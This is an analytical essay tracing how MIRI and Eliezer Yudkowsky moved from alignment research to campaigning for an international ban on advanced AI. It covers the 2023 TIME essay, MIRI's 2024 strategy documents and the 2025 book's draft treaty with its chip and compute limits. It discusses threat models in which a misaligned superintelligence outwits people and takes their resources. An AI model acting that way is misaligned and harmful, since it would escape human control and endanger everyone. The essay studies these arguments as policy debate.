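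Yudkowsky answered the first charge on 30 March. He wrote that every law rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail and the police may shoot them if they try to escape. He said a treaty that works may also require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He credited George Orwell and Robert Heinlein with teaching him to admit this, and said he had been frank about the harm partly so that opponents could argue it was too great. He distinguished lawful from unlawful force, and thought people who say they oppose violence usually mean unlawful force. He made the same argument in a later post, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where he described the force behind such a law as "meant to be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

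The next day he denied having suggested nuclear strikes. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He had meant that a coalition should be ready to destroy a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if the country that owned it threatened nuclear retaliation. He wanted the coalition to announce this well in advance, because he thought uncertainty about what countries would fight over had started both world wars. The essay supports his denial, since he had written of running "some risk of nuclear exchange", not of starting one.

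A better objection appeared in the comments under LessWrong's copy of Yudkowsky's essay, where several readers had defended the airstrike as ordinary treaty enforcement. One critic replied that a country outside a treaty hasn't agreed to anything, so bombing it can't be enforcement. Another said the proposed norm would probably lead to preemptive war, and noted that countries rarely go to war even over violations of arms treaties they have signed. Yudkowsky agreed that most treaties bind only their signatories and that his proposal was extraordinary, although he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He thought the plan had to apply to countries that hadn't signed, because getting every country to sign voluntarily would be impossible.

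Whether to call this violence is mostly a question about words, as one of his critics admitted. It matters more whether the policy would save more people than it put at risk. Suppose it lowers the chance of extinction by r and raises the chance of nuclear war by n, and that such a war would kill a fraction f of humanity. Counting only people alive today, the policy saves lives on average if:

r > n × f

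As an illustration, if the policy adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a war that would kill half of humanity, it has to remove more than 5 points of extinction risk to reduce expected deaths. That is about a twentieth of the risk for someone who puts it at 99%, as Yudkowsky more or less did, but half for someone who puts it at 10%. Some commenters who thought extinction much less likely than he did still considered AI dangerous enough to justify such measures. Others doubted that bombing GPU clusters would reduce the risk much, however large it was.

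The formula leaves out everyone who might live later. Including them strengthens Yudkowsky's case, because humanity could recover from a nuclear war but not from extinction. But one commenter pointed out that the survivors of a nuclear war over alignment might hate the subject and find it harder to cooperate, so the war would not simply give humanity a second chance.

Readers also disagreed about whether the essay helped. One reported that the prevailing view at a leading AI laboratory was that Yudkowsky sounded like "an unhinged lunatic". Others were glad that somebody had plainly said what they believed, and thought it would widen the Overton window. Within days, Fox News reporter Peter Doocy asked at a White House press briefing about the claim that everyone on Earth would die.

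### The TED talk

Yudkowsky spoke at TED in April. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he began by explaining that he had six minutes and no slides because the organisers had told him only on Friday that he needed to be there. He said he had more or less founded the field of alignment two decades earlier, when nobody else considered it rewarding enough to work on, and that he thought he had failed.

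He told the audience that if people built a superintelligence, everyone would die, and that he had no realistic plan. The best he could suggest was an international coalition that would ban large training runs, track GPU sales, monitor data centres and risk armed conflict to destroy an unmonitored data centre in a country outside the agreement.

He then said he didn't expect this to happen and expected everyone to die. He was warning people anyway because he didn't think it was his place to decide on humanity's behalf that it would choose death. He ended by saying that people outside the technology industry seemed to understand faster than people inside it, and that humanity might yet wake up one morning and decide to live.

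He had left this forecast out of his TIME essay, but he now gave it on stage to an audience of non-specialists. By then he had seen the essay come up in the White House press room, which had not made him noticeably more hopeful. In the questions after the talk, he said that he had not proposed that individuals use violence, and that the decisive argument against violence was that it wouldn't work.

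Few outsiders could watch the talk at first because the conference kept the recording behind a paywall. A copy appeared on a TEDx YouTube channel, probably by accident, but was soon removed. TED later released the talk to everyone under the title "Will superintelligent AI end the world?", which sounds much less certain than the talk itself.

### A political demand without political hope

Within about two months, Yudkowsky went from asking nothing of governments to asking for an enforced global ban. His position had also changed greatly since 2022, when he suggested in the comments under the "Death with Dignity" post that AI policy enthusiasts first try to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He thought this would be much easier than stopping AGI, and that they would either gain experience or lose their optimism. In 2023 he called for stopping AGI himself,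 although his estimate of the chance of success had barely changed.

A reviewer on LessWrong later quoted this advice and described the TIME essay as a milestone in MIRI's turn towards policy. In a reply that is evidently his, Yudkowsky said he had been arguing against people who thought there was no doom because policy would solve the problem. He was still not very optimistic about policy, but wrote that "there is just nothing else left."

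The earlier arithmetic shows how this is possible. The invented person began with a 1% chance of a halt and a 2% chance of survival without one. If the chance of a halt stays the same and the chance of survival without one falls to 0.5%, the overall chance of survival drops from about 2.6% to 1.1%, but more than half of that 1.1% now depends on governments. This person has good reason to start talking about treaties despite being more pessimistic than before.

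Yudkowsky also said he had become slightly more hopeful about politics because of what his friends had told him about the public. This supports the belief explanation, although the change was tiny and concerned how ordinary people reacted, not whether governments would sign a treaty. The change also fits MIRI's later statement that the public's response had surprised it. Yudkowsky still kept to his 2022 rule, since he didn't start believing the plan would work just because the other plans had failed.

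Three times in about two months, Yudkowsky addressed people who were new to the subject, and each time he told them they were probably going to die. This counts against the simplest version of the audience explanation, that speaking to the public was enough to make him hopeful. If anything, he was bleakest with the podcast audience, who had been given no reason to expect it.

The explanation could still hold if the change was gradual, since speakers can take time to learn what an audience needs, and Yudkowsky had just watched a podcast host struggle to find anything for listeners to do. He also hadn't planned these appearances as a campaign. The Bankless hosts wanted an episode about AI, TED invited him at short notice, and a LessWrong commenter who had spoken to a TIME staff writer said that the magazine had asked Yudkowsky for the essay. He was tired and on sabbatical, and he said what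 he thought without a publisher or press office to advise him. The three audiences, especially the cryptocurrency investors, were also unrepresentative of the general public. All three appearances were Yudkowsky's alone, so they can't show how Soares would have spoken to the same people.

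## How MIRI explained its change of strategy

MIRI announced its new direction in October 2023, some months after Yudkowsky's appearances on Bankless, in TIME and at TED. Gretta Duleba, its new communications manager, wrote that MIRI would continue to support technical research, but no longer as its top priority. In the same announcement, Soares explained why he was handing leadership to Bourgon. He wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he hadn't seen many hopeful paths. This had "changed somewhat" over the previous year or so, he wrote, because people everywhere were paying more attention to AI, which opened up new social and political possibilities. He thought Bourgon was better placed to make use of them.

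Bourgon gave the fuller explanation in MIRI's January 2024 Mission and Strategy Update. He assumed his readers already knew MIRI and its arguments, so his audience was much the same as Yudkowsky's in 2022.

### Two changes of belief

Bourgon admitted that until recently MIRI had put much more hope in alignment than in an international agreement, which would obviously be difficult to reach and enforce. It had hoped that aligned AI could somehow stop AGI from spreading, much like the pivotal act Yudkowsky described in 2022. MIRI changed its mind because it lost more of its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the moderate success of its communications made it more hopeful about persuading people.

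Yudkowsky's earlier statements, up to the Bankless interview of February 2023, support Bourgon's account that MIRI was previously more focused on research.

In the *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) told MIRI's supporters that the organisation had become increasingly pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

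Bourgon wrote in January that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but MIRI chose them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. Yudkowsky gave much the same reason for turning to policy, saying that there was nothing else left.

Bourgon also wrote that the situation, though still bleak, looked "a little less bleak" than it had a year earlier, and he credited the shift in public conversation. If he was right, hope for a political solution must have risen more than hope for a technical one had fallen.

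### The events MIRI cited

The bad news was that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some people at MIRI more than they had expected. The models made it seem more plausible to them that developers could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. This suggests that researchers have less time to solve alignment, which is enough to reduce hope for a technical solution, though it isn't direct evidence about how hard alignment is. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, and the median estimate was nine years away.

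The good news, Bourgon wrote, was that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than MIRI expected, and that their responses had been "pretty reasonable". He gave the reception of the Bankless interview and the TIME essay as examples, and said the essay was the magazine's most visited page for a week. He also thought that opinion had shifted among AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, had spoken publicly about the danger. The chief executives of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

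Bourgon's last example was a United States Senate forum that he attended. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests for their p(doom), while senators and their staff took notes. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest at the beginning of the year.

Duleba had explained part of the surprise in the comments under the October announcement. People at MIRI were used to failing to persuade people in the technology industry, she wrote, and had wrongly assumed that everyone would react the same way. Now that ordinary people could try GPT-4, AGI no longer sounded like distant science fiction to them. She also wrote that MIRI had long kept quiet because the prevailing view there was that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite people and speed up its development. By 2023 many of her colleagues thought that AI had already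 attracted so much money and attention that keeping quiet no longer helped.

The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 led MIRI to think researchers had less time, and it gave the public a reason to listen.

None of these events shows a government moving towards a halt. They show attention, and in the senators' case curiosity. How much they should have raised MIRI's estimate depends on how surprising they were. In the earlier invented example, the chance of a halt had to rise from 1% to about 3.5% to make up for the lost technical hope. That multiplies the odds by about 3.6:

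(3.5 / 96.5) ÷ (1 / 99) ≈ 3.6

Evidence can justify this if it is 3.6 times as likely in a world heading for a halt as in a world that isn't. If a halt requires widespread public concern, seeing that concern is strong enough evidence as long as it would arise in no more than about 28% of worlds without a halt (1/3.6 ≈ 0.28). People at MIRI apparently thought such concern was very unlikely, so seeing it could reasonably make them somewhat more hopeful.

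The success of ChatGPT probably contributed to the popular essay, the statement signed by executives and the Senate's curiosity, so they shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence.

The order of events matters too. Yudkowsky demanded a worldwide shutdown in March 2023, before MIRI could have learned from the public response. The Senate forum took place in December, two months after MIRI announced its new priorities, so it may have confirmed the decision but could not have caused it. Stewart later wrote that Yudkowsky had "kicked off our new wave of public outreach" with the TIME essay. That description makes his largely unplanned appearances sound like the start of a campaign.

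Bourgon also argued for starting policy work even if politicians were not yet ready for a halt, because it could prove useful if something later alarmed them, such as a major AI disaster that humanity survived. In October 2022, Soares had argued that an alarming accident would do little to change policy. MIRI was still not predicting that an accident would change policy, but it now considered the possibility worth preparing for. This was a small change of belief that a general reader would hardly have noticed.

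### What MIRI thought a halt could achieve

In January MIRI asked for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them from malicious or careless users. If governments weren't yet willing to do that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

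Bourgon added in a footnote that Soares and Yudkowsky didn't think people should attempt alignment at all at their current level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. On this view, a halt would allow time to develop these smarter researchers as well as giving today's researchers more time.

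In May, a commenter on MIRI's newly published communications strategy argued that limiting the size of training runs would hardly slow improvements in algorithms, because researchers can find most of these using small experiments. He thought that even a full pause on runs larger than the current record would less than double the time available. He asked what Yudkowsky and Soares hoped would happen in twice the time that wouldn't happen otherwise.

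Duleba answered that if powerful people really understood the problem, they could adapt their policies as the technology changed. She added that even a modest delay might allow some form of human enhancement to start working. She said that, as she understood it, Yudkowsky had more hope in political solutions than he had a few years earlier but did not expect them to work. She called MIRI's proposals "an incredible longshot".

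Others doubted that enhancement could come soon enough. One commenter under the January update estimated that selecting embryos for intelligence would take decades or generations, and saw no way to upload minds or raise intelligence by gene editing within the next few decades. Another replied that researchers already knew enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. Even so, such a child would take many years to grow up and become an alignment researcher, so a halt that relied on this method would have to last much longer than twice the time MIRI thought was left.

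### A new audience and an unsoftened message

On 29 May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy, in which Duleba said the aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide before it is too late. She named policymakers and their staff as the main audience. Some of them lack the background to judge MIRI's claims, so she also wanted to reach the people they ask for advice, especially those with experience in national security. She included the general public because elected politicians want to please their voters.

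MIRI had previously spent most of its time on alignment research and on audiences who might do technical work. Duleba did not want to abandon those audiences, partly because only they could hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard. But most of the new material would be introductory. She also did not expect to persuade most of the people officials recognise as AI experts.

Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, stay inside the Overton window and save MIRI's credibility for when it mattered. She rejected this for three reasons. First, many other organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach, and she wrote that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a watered-down version. Second, she thought audiences were numb to ordinary political talk and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Third, and probably most important in her view, MIRI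 was asking for such drastic measures that only the full message could motivate them. She expected politicians to bargain a weaker demand down to something useless, and thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

Her argument is mostly about what works, whereas Yudkowsky's 2022 rule against false hope was also ethical. The two lead to the same conduct as long as frankness is effective. MIRI's staff seem to have treated frankness as a principle as well. A new employee wrote in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* that they wanted to sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants, "and no more", and did not say things they believed were untrue.

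MIRI refused to soften its message, but it could still choose its words more carefully. Duleba had helped edit the TIME essay before she joined MIRI, and in October 2023 she called the wording about airstrikes a mistake. She said nobody involved had foreseen how people would take it, and that they would probably have made the meaning clearer if they had.

She also planned to give different readers different amounts of detail. Her planned projects included a new website for newcomers, "a short, powerful book for general audiences" and an online reference for the complications the book would have to omit. In the comments under the January update, someone who wrote as part of MIRI argued that policymakers can fairly easily check that alignment is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it, but that it is much harder for them to check that humanity is probably generations away from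 solving it. MIRI could therefore stress the first two points in public without giving up the third.

In the strategy, Duleba called a worldwide shutdown "the most viable path" and said that persuading governments would not be easy, but she did not repeat Bourgon's statement that the effort would very probably fail. A commenter objected that readers need to know whether a strategy is a long shot. Duleba agreed that this was reasonable and said MIRI had been clear about the odds in January. She added, "we mostly just expect to die", but said they would keep trying not to while they could see any viable path.

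Someone who read only the main text of the strategy could have thought MIRI was much more optimistic than it was, but anyone who asked got a very bleak answer. This modestly supports the audience explanation, because MIRI left the forecast out of a document about persuasion while it still believed the forecast. The answers also show that MIRI wasn't hiding it.

### The case for keeping research central

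Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, disagreed with the new priorities, and Bourgon included her dissent in a footnote to MIRI's January update. Thiergart accepted that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for effective regulation. But in the longer term, she thought research was what MIRI did best, and she wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on it and hire more people for experimental work.

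She wanted much of the research to support regulation, for instance by working out which measurements a safety standard should rely on. She was not asking for a return to the old plan of solving alignment before anyone built AGI. She thought the debate lacked strong technical arguments, ideally based on experiments, for government scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI laboratories, and that these were needed more urgently than philosophical arguments for the public. She also thought that influencing laboratories and building agreement among scientists were more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

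Part of her advice matches what MIRI did next. By April 2024, MIRI was building a small team that included Thiergart to study the technical side of AI regulation. It still went ahead with the public campaign.

Commenters under the update raised a different objection, that MIRI had given up on alignment too soon. One thought researchers might solve it, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. By this commenter's count, only 10 to 20 people had tried original lines of attack, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions, so their failures were weak evidence of what others might achieve. The commenter compared the situation to late 19th-century physics, when physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought carried light, because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Someone looking at the field shortly before Einstein published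 special relativity might have concluded that the problem was hopeless. The commenter wanted more people to develop their own approaches and feared that widespread hopelessness would discourage them.

This is a good argument against certainty, but a weaker one against MIRI's decision. Sudden breakthroughs do happen, but nobody can schedule them, and MIRI claimed that one would probably not come in time. The historical examples are also biased towards success, because Einstein, Newton and Darwin are famous for solving their problems, and people rarely tell stories about problems that stayed unsolved for another century.

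Another critic recalled that MIRI had once been overconfident about solving alignment quickly, and thought it was probably now overconfident about how difficult alignment is. The critic put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 50%, with a similar chance of doom even if alignment succeeded. Though this fell short of MIRI's near-certainty, the critic considered it more than enough to justify something like a pause. The critic worried that if MIRI was wrong about alignment, its mistake could discredit everyone else who called for a pause.

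The commenter writing as part of MIRI was not worried about relying on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, but said that without it they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". MIRI's two changes of belief are therefore connected. Its leaders became more hopeful that governments might act, and they wanted this largely because they had so little hope in research.

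Another complaint was that MIRI had demoralised young people who might have solved the problem. One reader replied that people should do what they think will work, not something they expect to fail just because it might trick others into trying. This reader had also found MIRI's decision demoralising but intended to keep working.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett rejected more of MIRI's case in the comments under the May strategy. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, whereas he understood several people at MIRI to put doom above 80% without a global pause. He complained that they seldom made new predictions that others could check before the catastrophe. He also doubted that a pause would make AI much safer, and thought it might even increase the danger by concentrating power. Under the earlier formula, his views mean that raising the chance of a halt would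 gain almost nothing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who holds a milder version of MIRI's views, answered the complaint about predictions. He argued that the optimistic theories were no easier to test, because they and MIRI's theories predict much the same events until it is nearly too late. If so, the lack of early confirmation doesn't favour either side, and outsiders have little to judge by except the arguments and each person's record. Kokotajlo thought some other people had better forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

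Researchers still disagree about whether MIRI despaired too early. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, one researcher left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, and the British programme director David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives a positive view of current models' alignment but raises serious concerns about future models. Current models' good behaviour would show that MIRI had been too gloomy only if much more capable systems behaved well too, and MIRI always argued that they might not.

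### How far to trust MIRI's own account

MIRI gave this explanation more than a year and a half before the book came out, so its leaders did not invent political hope to sell copies. MIRI first told people who knew the subject that it had been wrong about the public and that a halt had become more likely, and it gave reasons they could check. This supports the explanation that its beliefs had changed.

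MIRI said it was deliberately addressing new people, in simpler terms and with less detail. By its own account, its belief changed first, and this led it to change its audience. But much of the evidence for the new belief came from Yudkowsky's first encounters with that audience, so the order is not entirely clear.

MIRI had reasons to give this explanation whether or not it was true. Its research push had failed, morale was low, and its staff still wanted to prevent human extinction. People in that position are likely to notice signs that another plan might work, and may overestimate the significance of a friendly reception. In its later year-end account, MIRI said that it had scaled back its alignment ambitions in 2021 and 2022 while it reconsidered its strategy, so it was already looking for another plan when the public began to listen.

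MIRI's leaders expressed only faint hope, which counts against the idea that they simply talked themselves into it. People defending a new plan to supporters and possible recruits don't usually say it will very probably fail. Duleba's post asked readers to donate and apply for jobs, but she told them in the comments that she and her colleagues mostly expected to die.

Thiergart saw the same events from inside MIRI and dissented. She agreed that regulation was worth pursuing but did not expect much from it in the next few years. Her dissent shows that the events of 2023 alone did not settle whether MIRI should put its main effort into a public campaign. Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky also had to judge how much interest from voters and senators was worth, and they did so after losing most of their hope in the alternative.

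## What the 2025 book says about hope

The short book for general readers that MIRI was planning in 2024 came out in September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, credits Soares with about half the work of turning Yudkowsky's long, polarising writing into something a popular audience could read. Most of the book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. The last two chapters, "Shut It Down" and "Where There's Life, There's Hope", discuss what people can do about it, and Yudkowsky and Soares continue the discussion in a long online supplement.

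### A title that begins with "if"

The title sounds like a forecast of extinction, but it is a conditional statement. In symbols, the authors claim that:

P(everyone dies | someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods) ≈ 1

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula contains no estimate of the chance that someone builds a superintelligence. Humanity could therefore escape by not building one, or by waiting until researchers have very different methods and understand them far better. Yudkowsky and Soares think companies are moving much too fast for researchers to develop those methods and that understanding first, so they ask governments to stop the companies.

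AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky and Soares chose the "if" deliberately and that the last part of the book is more hopeful than the rest. But their hope depends on somebody intervening, because they expect someone to build superintelligence otherwise. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the legal site Lawfare, quotes their view that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". Companies are trying to build it, stand to profit from it and could use AI to speed up their own research.

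The book's argument that everyone would die is much the same as in MIRI's essay *The Problem*. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that training a system to succeed makes it act as if it wants things, as a chess program acts as if it wants to win. They argue that a superintelligence whose wants differed from its makers' intentions would have little use for people, could easily outwit them, and would take the resources people need to live.

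### The terms of the treaty

In "Shut It Down", Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a worldwide ban on advanced AI development. The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 13* calls this "the only real path forward". Under their proposal, anyone who puts together more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 would have to let international monitors check how the chips are used. Governments would ban research that makes AI more powerful or cheaper to train. They would enforce the ban everywhere, if necessary by bombing a data centre, even if the country that owned it threatened nuclear retaliation. Yudkowsky had made similar demands in TIME but hadn't specified a number of chips.

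The supplement's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes into more detail. The authors admit they aren't policymakers or well versed in international law, and they describe their numbers as guesses. The draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips without monitoring, twice the book's limit. Sixteen cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Each country would have 120 days to move larger collections to declared sites. Inspectors could watch the chips there, and the supplement's commentary adds that other countries could more easily destroy them if the owner kept breaking the treaty.

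The draft also limits how much calculation may go into training an AI. It measures this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums a chip performs. Sixteen H100s can do at most 16 × 990 trillion operations a second, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Dividing each limit by that speed gives the time such a group of chips would need to reach it:

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time for 16 H100s at full speed |
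|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report it first, and inspectors may monitor or pause it | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than 73 days |

A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours, so the draft would stop anything like today's largest training runs. It would also make secret training from scratch very slow for anyone who stayed below the chip limit. It gives much less protection against further training of an existing model, because 16 unmonitored chips could pass the limit on such training in about ten weeks. A commenter under one review of the book noted a similar weakness, that developers had produced the reasoning models of early 2025 mostly by fine-tuning older models whose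 expensive training was already complete.

This is one reason the authors want to restrict research as well as chips. Under the draft, a new International Superintelligence Agency would decide whether to ban or supervise particular work on better training methods, more efficient chips and alternatives to machine learning. It could interview people who used to do such research and track where they live and work. It could also order inspections of suspicious sites if a majority of its 15-member council approved each one, and the country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats on the agency's council, but no veto.

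If a country went ahead anyway, the other members would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, whether or not the country had signed. Critics of the TIME essay had objected that bombing a country outside a treaty can't count as enforcing it. The draft justifies such attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Article 51 covers self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", so applying it to a data centre that has harmed nobody yet would require a very broad reading.

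Some governments might prefer to prepare for a shutdown without starting one. MIRI had accepted this "off switch" as second best in January 2024. Yudkowsky and Soares don't recommend it in the supplement, because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. They add that MIRI's technical governance team is still working on such proposals.

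### Why they think a halt could work

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that governments already control many technologies. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, in the book's supplement, notes that private companies can't enrich uranium without permission and that every American state requires a licensing exam for hairdressers. Yudkowsky and Soares think governments regulate too much. They believe the American drug regulator kills more people by delaying good medicines than it saves by blocking bad ones, and they would find it absurd if humanity could restrain medicine and housing but not superintelligence. They would let people keep using present chatbots and would allow exceptions for medical AI under supervision.

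They also cite cases in which countries abandoned a dangerous race. The website for their proposed protest, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, notes that humanity stopped building ever larger nuclear warheads and gave up some of the most dangerous biological weapons. The book also draws on the Cold War and the repair of the ozone layer. In the supplement's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they note that there has been no large-scale nuclear war in the more than eighty years since the atomic bomb was invented. They cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as an example of a country using limited force against another's nuclear programme.

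These cases show that governments can restrain a technology, but the nuclear example also shows how they can fail. The notes to the draft treaty acknowledge that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons in spite of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has lived with those four failures. If, as the authors argue, it could not survive one country building a superintelligence, a treaty that worked only as well as the nuclear one would not be good enough.

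Yudkowsky and Soares think some features of AI development make it easier to monitor. In the supplement's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, they explain that only a few firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, can make the most advanced chips. These firms need a 200-ton machine made by one Dutch company, ASML. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy this supply chain. Training a leading model takes a data centre that uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can find these sites.

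A government could hide a data center inside a mountain but would still have to power it. The authors give the example of the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, an American military bunker whose diesel generators could probably power about 10,000 advanced chips by burning roughly one tanker truck of fuel a day. A site with 200,000 chips would need 20 trucks a day, and other countries' intelligence services would probably notice them.

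In the supplement to the chapter, the authors write that monitoring can't last forever, so even a successful halt would have to end some day. As in MIRI's 2024 update, they suggest using the time to make people more intelligent. They think another eighty years "might well be enough".

### What they ask readers to do

In the final chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares ask politicians and officials to say openly that they would support a treaty if enough other powers did too. They ask journalists to cover the subject well, and people who work in the field to persuade their colleagues. Everyone else can talk to people they know, vote and protest. These are the usual methods of democratic politics, and Yudkowsky had suggested almost none of them in 2023 when podcast listeners asked him what they could do.

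A politician who follows this advice doesn't have to propose that their own country stop first. If the United States halted while China continued, it would give up its lead without making anyone safe. If each government says it would stop provided the others did, they can find out whether enough support exists before any of them risks stopping.

The protest works in a similar way. People pledge to march in Washington, but only if 100,000 people make the same promise, because the organisers think a small march could send the wrong message. This condition prevents a small march but doesn't add supporters. At one count, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the target.

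The authors want all of these people to talk about extinction plainly. The supplement's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* argues that policy has to be grounded in the facts of the situation, "not in safe-seeming messaging". While still working on the text, the authors added that this approach seemed to be "paying off more and more", citing what politicians had said about superintelligence in the summer of 2025.

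### Whether they expect a halt

The supplement's *Is the situation hopeless?* begins with the word "No". Yudkowsky and Soares call the effort to stop superintelligence "a fight we can win" and say it doesn't look easy but does look "genuinely doable". They don't say that a halt is likely or give its probability. The last chapter's title, "where there's life, there's hope", means only that it isn't too late, which would be true even if the odds were terrible.

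Their answer about countries that might reject a ban helps to explain what they mean by doable. They write that "there is a question of whether world leaders will come to believe these facts", but that if leaders do believe them, stopping the race isn't unrealistic. This divides the chance of a halt in two:

P(halt) ≈ P(leaders understand the danger) × P(halt given that they understand)

The supplement is optimistic about the second probability but takes almost no position on the first. Someone who sees a 5% chance that leaders will understand soon enough, and an 80% chance that they would then agree on a halt, puts the chance of a halt at 4%. That person could honestly call a halt doable while still expecting to die.

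The supplement therefore doesn't contradict Duleba's 2024 description of MIRI's proposals as an incredible longshot. But "genuinely doable" is much more encouraging, and most readers would probably guess that it means better odds than that. MIRI's leaders may have become more hopeful by 2025, since they could point to politicians who had begun to talk about superintelligence. They may also have chosen warmer words for readers new to the subject. The book and its supplement don't show whether the leaders' views changed or only their wording, because both were written for the new audience and neither gives odds of success.

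Yudkowsky and Soares expect any hope of stopping AI to be temporary. They warn that the longer chip production continues, the harder it becomes to track every chip, and that better algorithms will let people do dangerous work with fewer chips. They write that stopping AI "gets harder every month", and that governments may eventually be unable to do it at all. Their plan assumes that governments act soon. They say the alternatives would take away more of people's freedom and be more likely to fail.

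### How the book differs from the 2022 texts

The book and the 2022 texts agree about alignment but not about what governments can do.

| Question | Yudkowsky in 2021 and 2022 | The book and its supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Can researchers align a superintelligence in time? | No | No |
| What should people aim for? | A more dignified death, measured in log odds | An international ban |
| Will people in power listen? | No | A growing number of elected officials already take the threat seriously |
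| Who could stop every developer? | Whoever first has a powerful aligned AI | A coalition of governments |
| What if a few major governments hold back? | Someone else builds AGI within about two years | Together they could deter everyone else |
| Is it worth alarming the public? | Probably not | Yes |

Kraus quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as writing that the challenge is "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill". Their technical pessimism has barely changed. They still doubt that an alarming accident would change policy much, and warn in the supplement that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks".

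The 2025 book no longer uses the language of dignity. In 2022 Yudkowsky told readers not to set their hearts on survival, whereas he and Soares now ask them to fight for it. Their arithmetic is consistent with either message. For example, someone who raises the chance of a halt from 4% to 8% has added about one bit of log odds, which in the terms of 2022 is one unit of dignity. But people who have just learned of the danger will probably find it easier to work for a treaty than for a more dignified defeat.

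Yudkowsky and Soares have changed their view most on what happens when some developers hold back. They still believe that one country can't solve the problem alone. According to the march website, if only one country stopped, others would carry on until one of them built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky once expected cooperation between a few major governments to gain two years at most. But he and Soares now imagine the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain telling the rest of the world that they would treat any attempt to build a superintelligence as a threat to their lives. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a leader who disagreed "probably wouldn't want to try their luck".

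Yudkowsky mentioned a complete worldwide halt in 2022 only as an exception, but in the 2025 book it is the plan. The book also gives a more hopeful account of the hardware. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that GPUs were everywhere, while in 2025 he and Soares stressed that few companies can make the best ones and that a leading model needs an enormous number of them in one place. Both descriptions were true, but by 2025 leading developers were using larger data centres, which were easier to find.

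As in the TIME essay, inspectors and, if necessary, air forces would do what the pivotal act was meant to do, so researchers could work on alignment during the halt instead of having to solve it first. The whole plan therefore depends on governments, which Yudkowsky had scorned most.

### Whether a treaty is a plan

One sympathetic reviewer, a blogger who has also made grants for AI safety work, found the treaty reasonable if the book was right about the danger. He did not doubt that the major powers could run such a system once they all wanted it, because they had done similar things before. He thought the book spent too long on the inspections and too little on how to get those powers to want a treaty. He compared this emphasis to socialists discussing which jobs they will have after the revolution.

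Yudkowsky and Soares reply that leaders haven't acted because they don't understand the threat, and explain in the supplement that this is why they wrote the book. This tells readers where to start, and governments can cooperate later through the promises to stop if others stop. But the reply assumes that people who understand the argument will mostly accept it, and some reviewers who had read the whole book did not. It also does little to address leaders who accept the argument but delay acting because the next election is closer.

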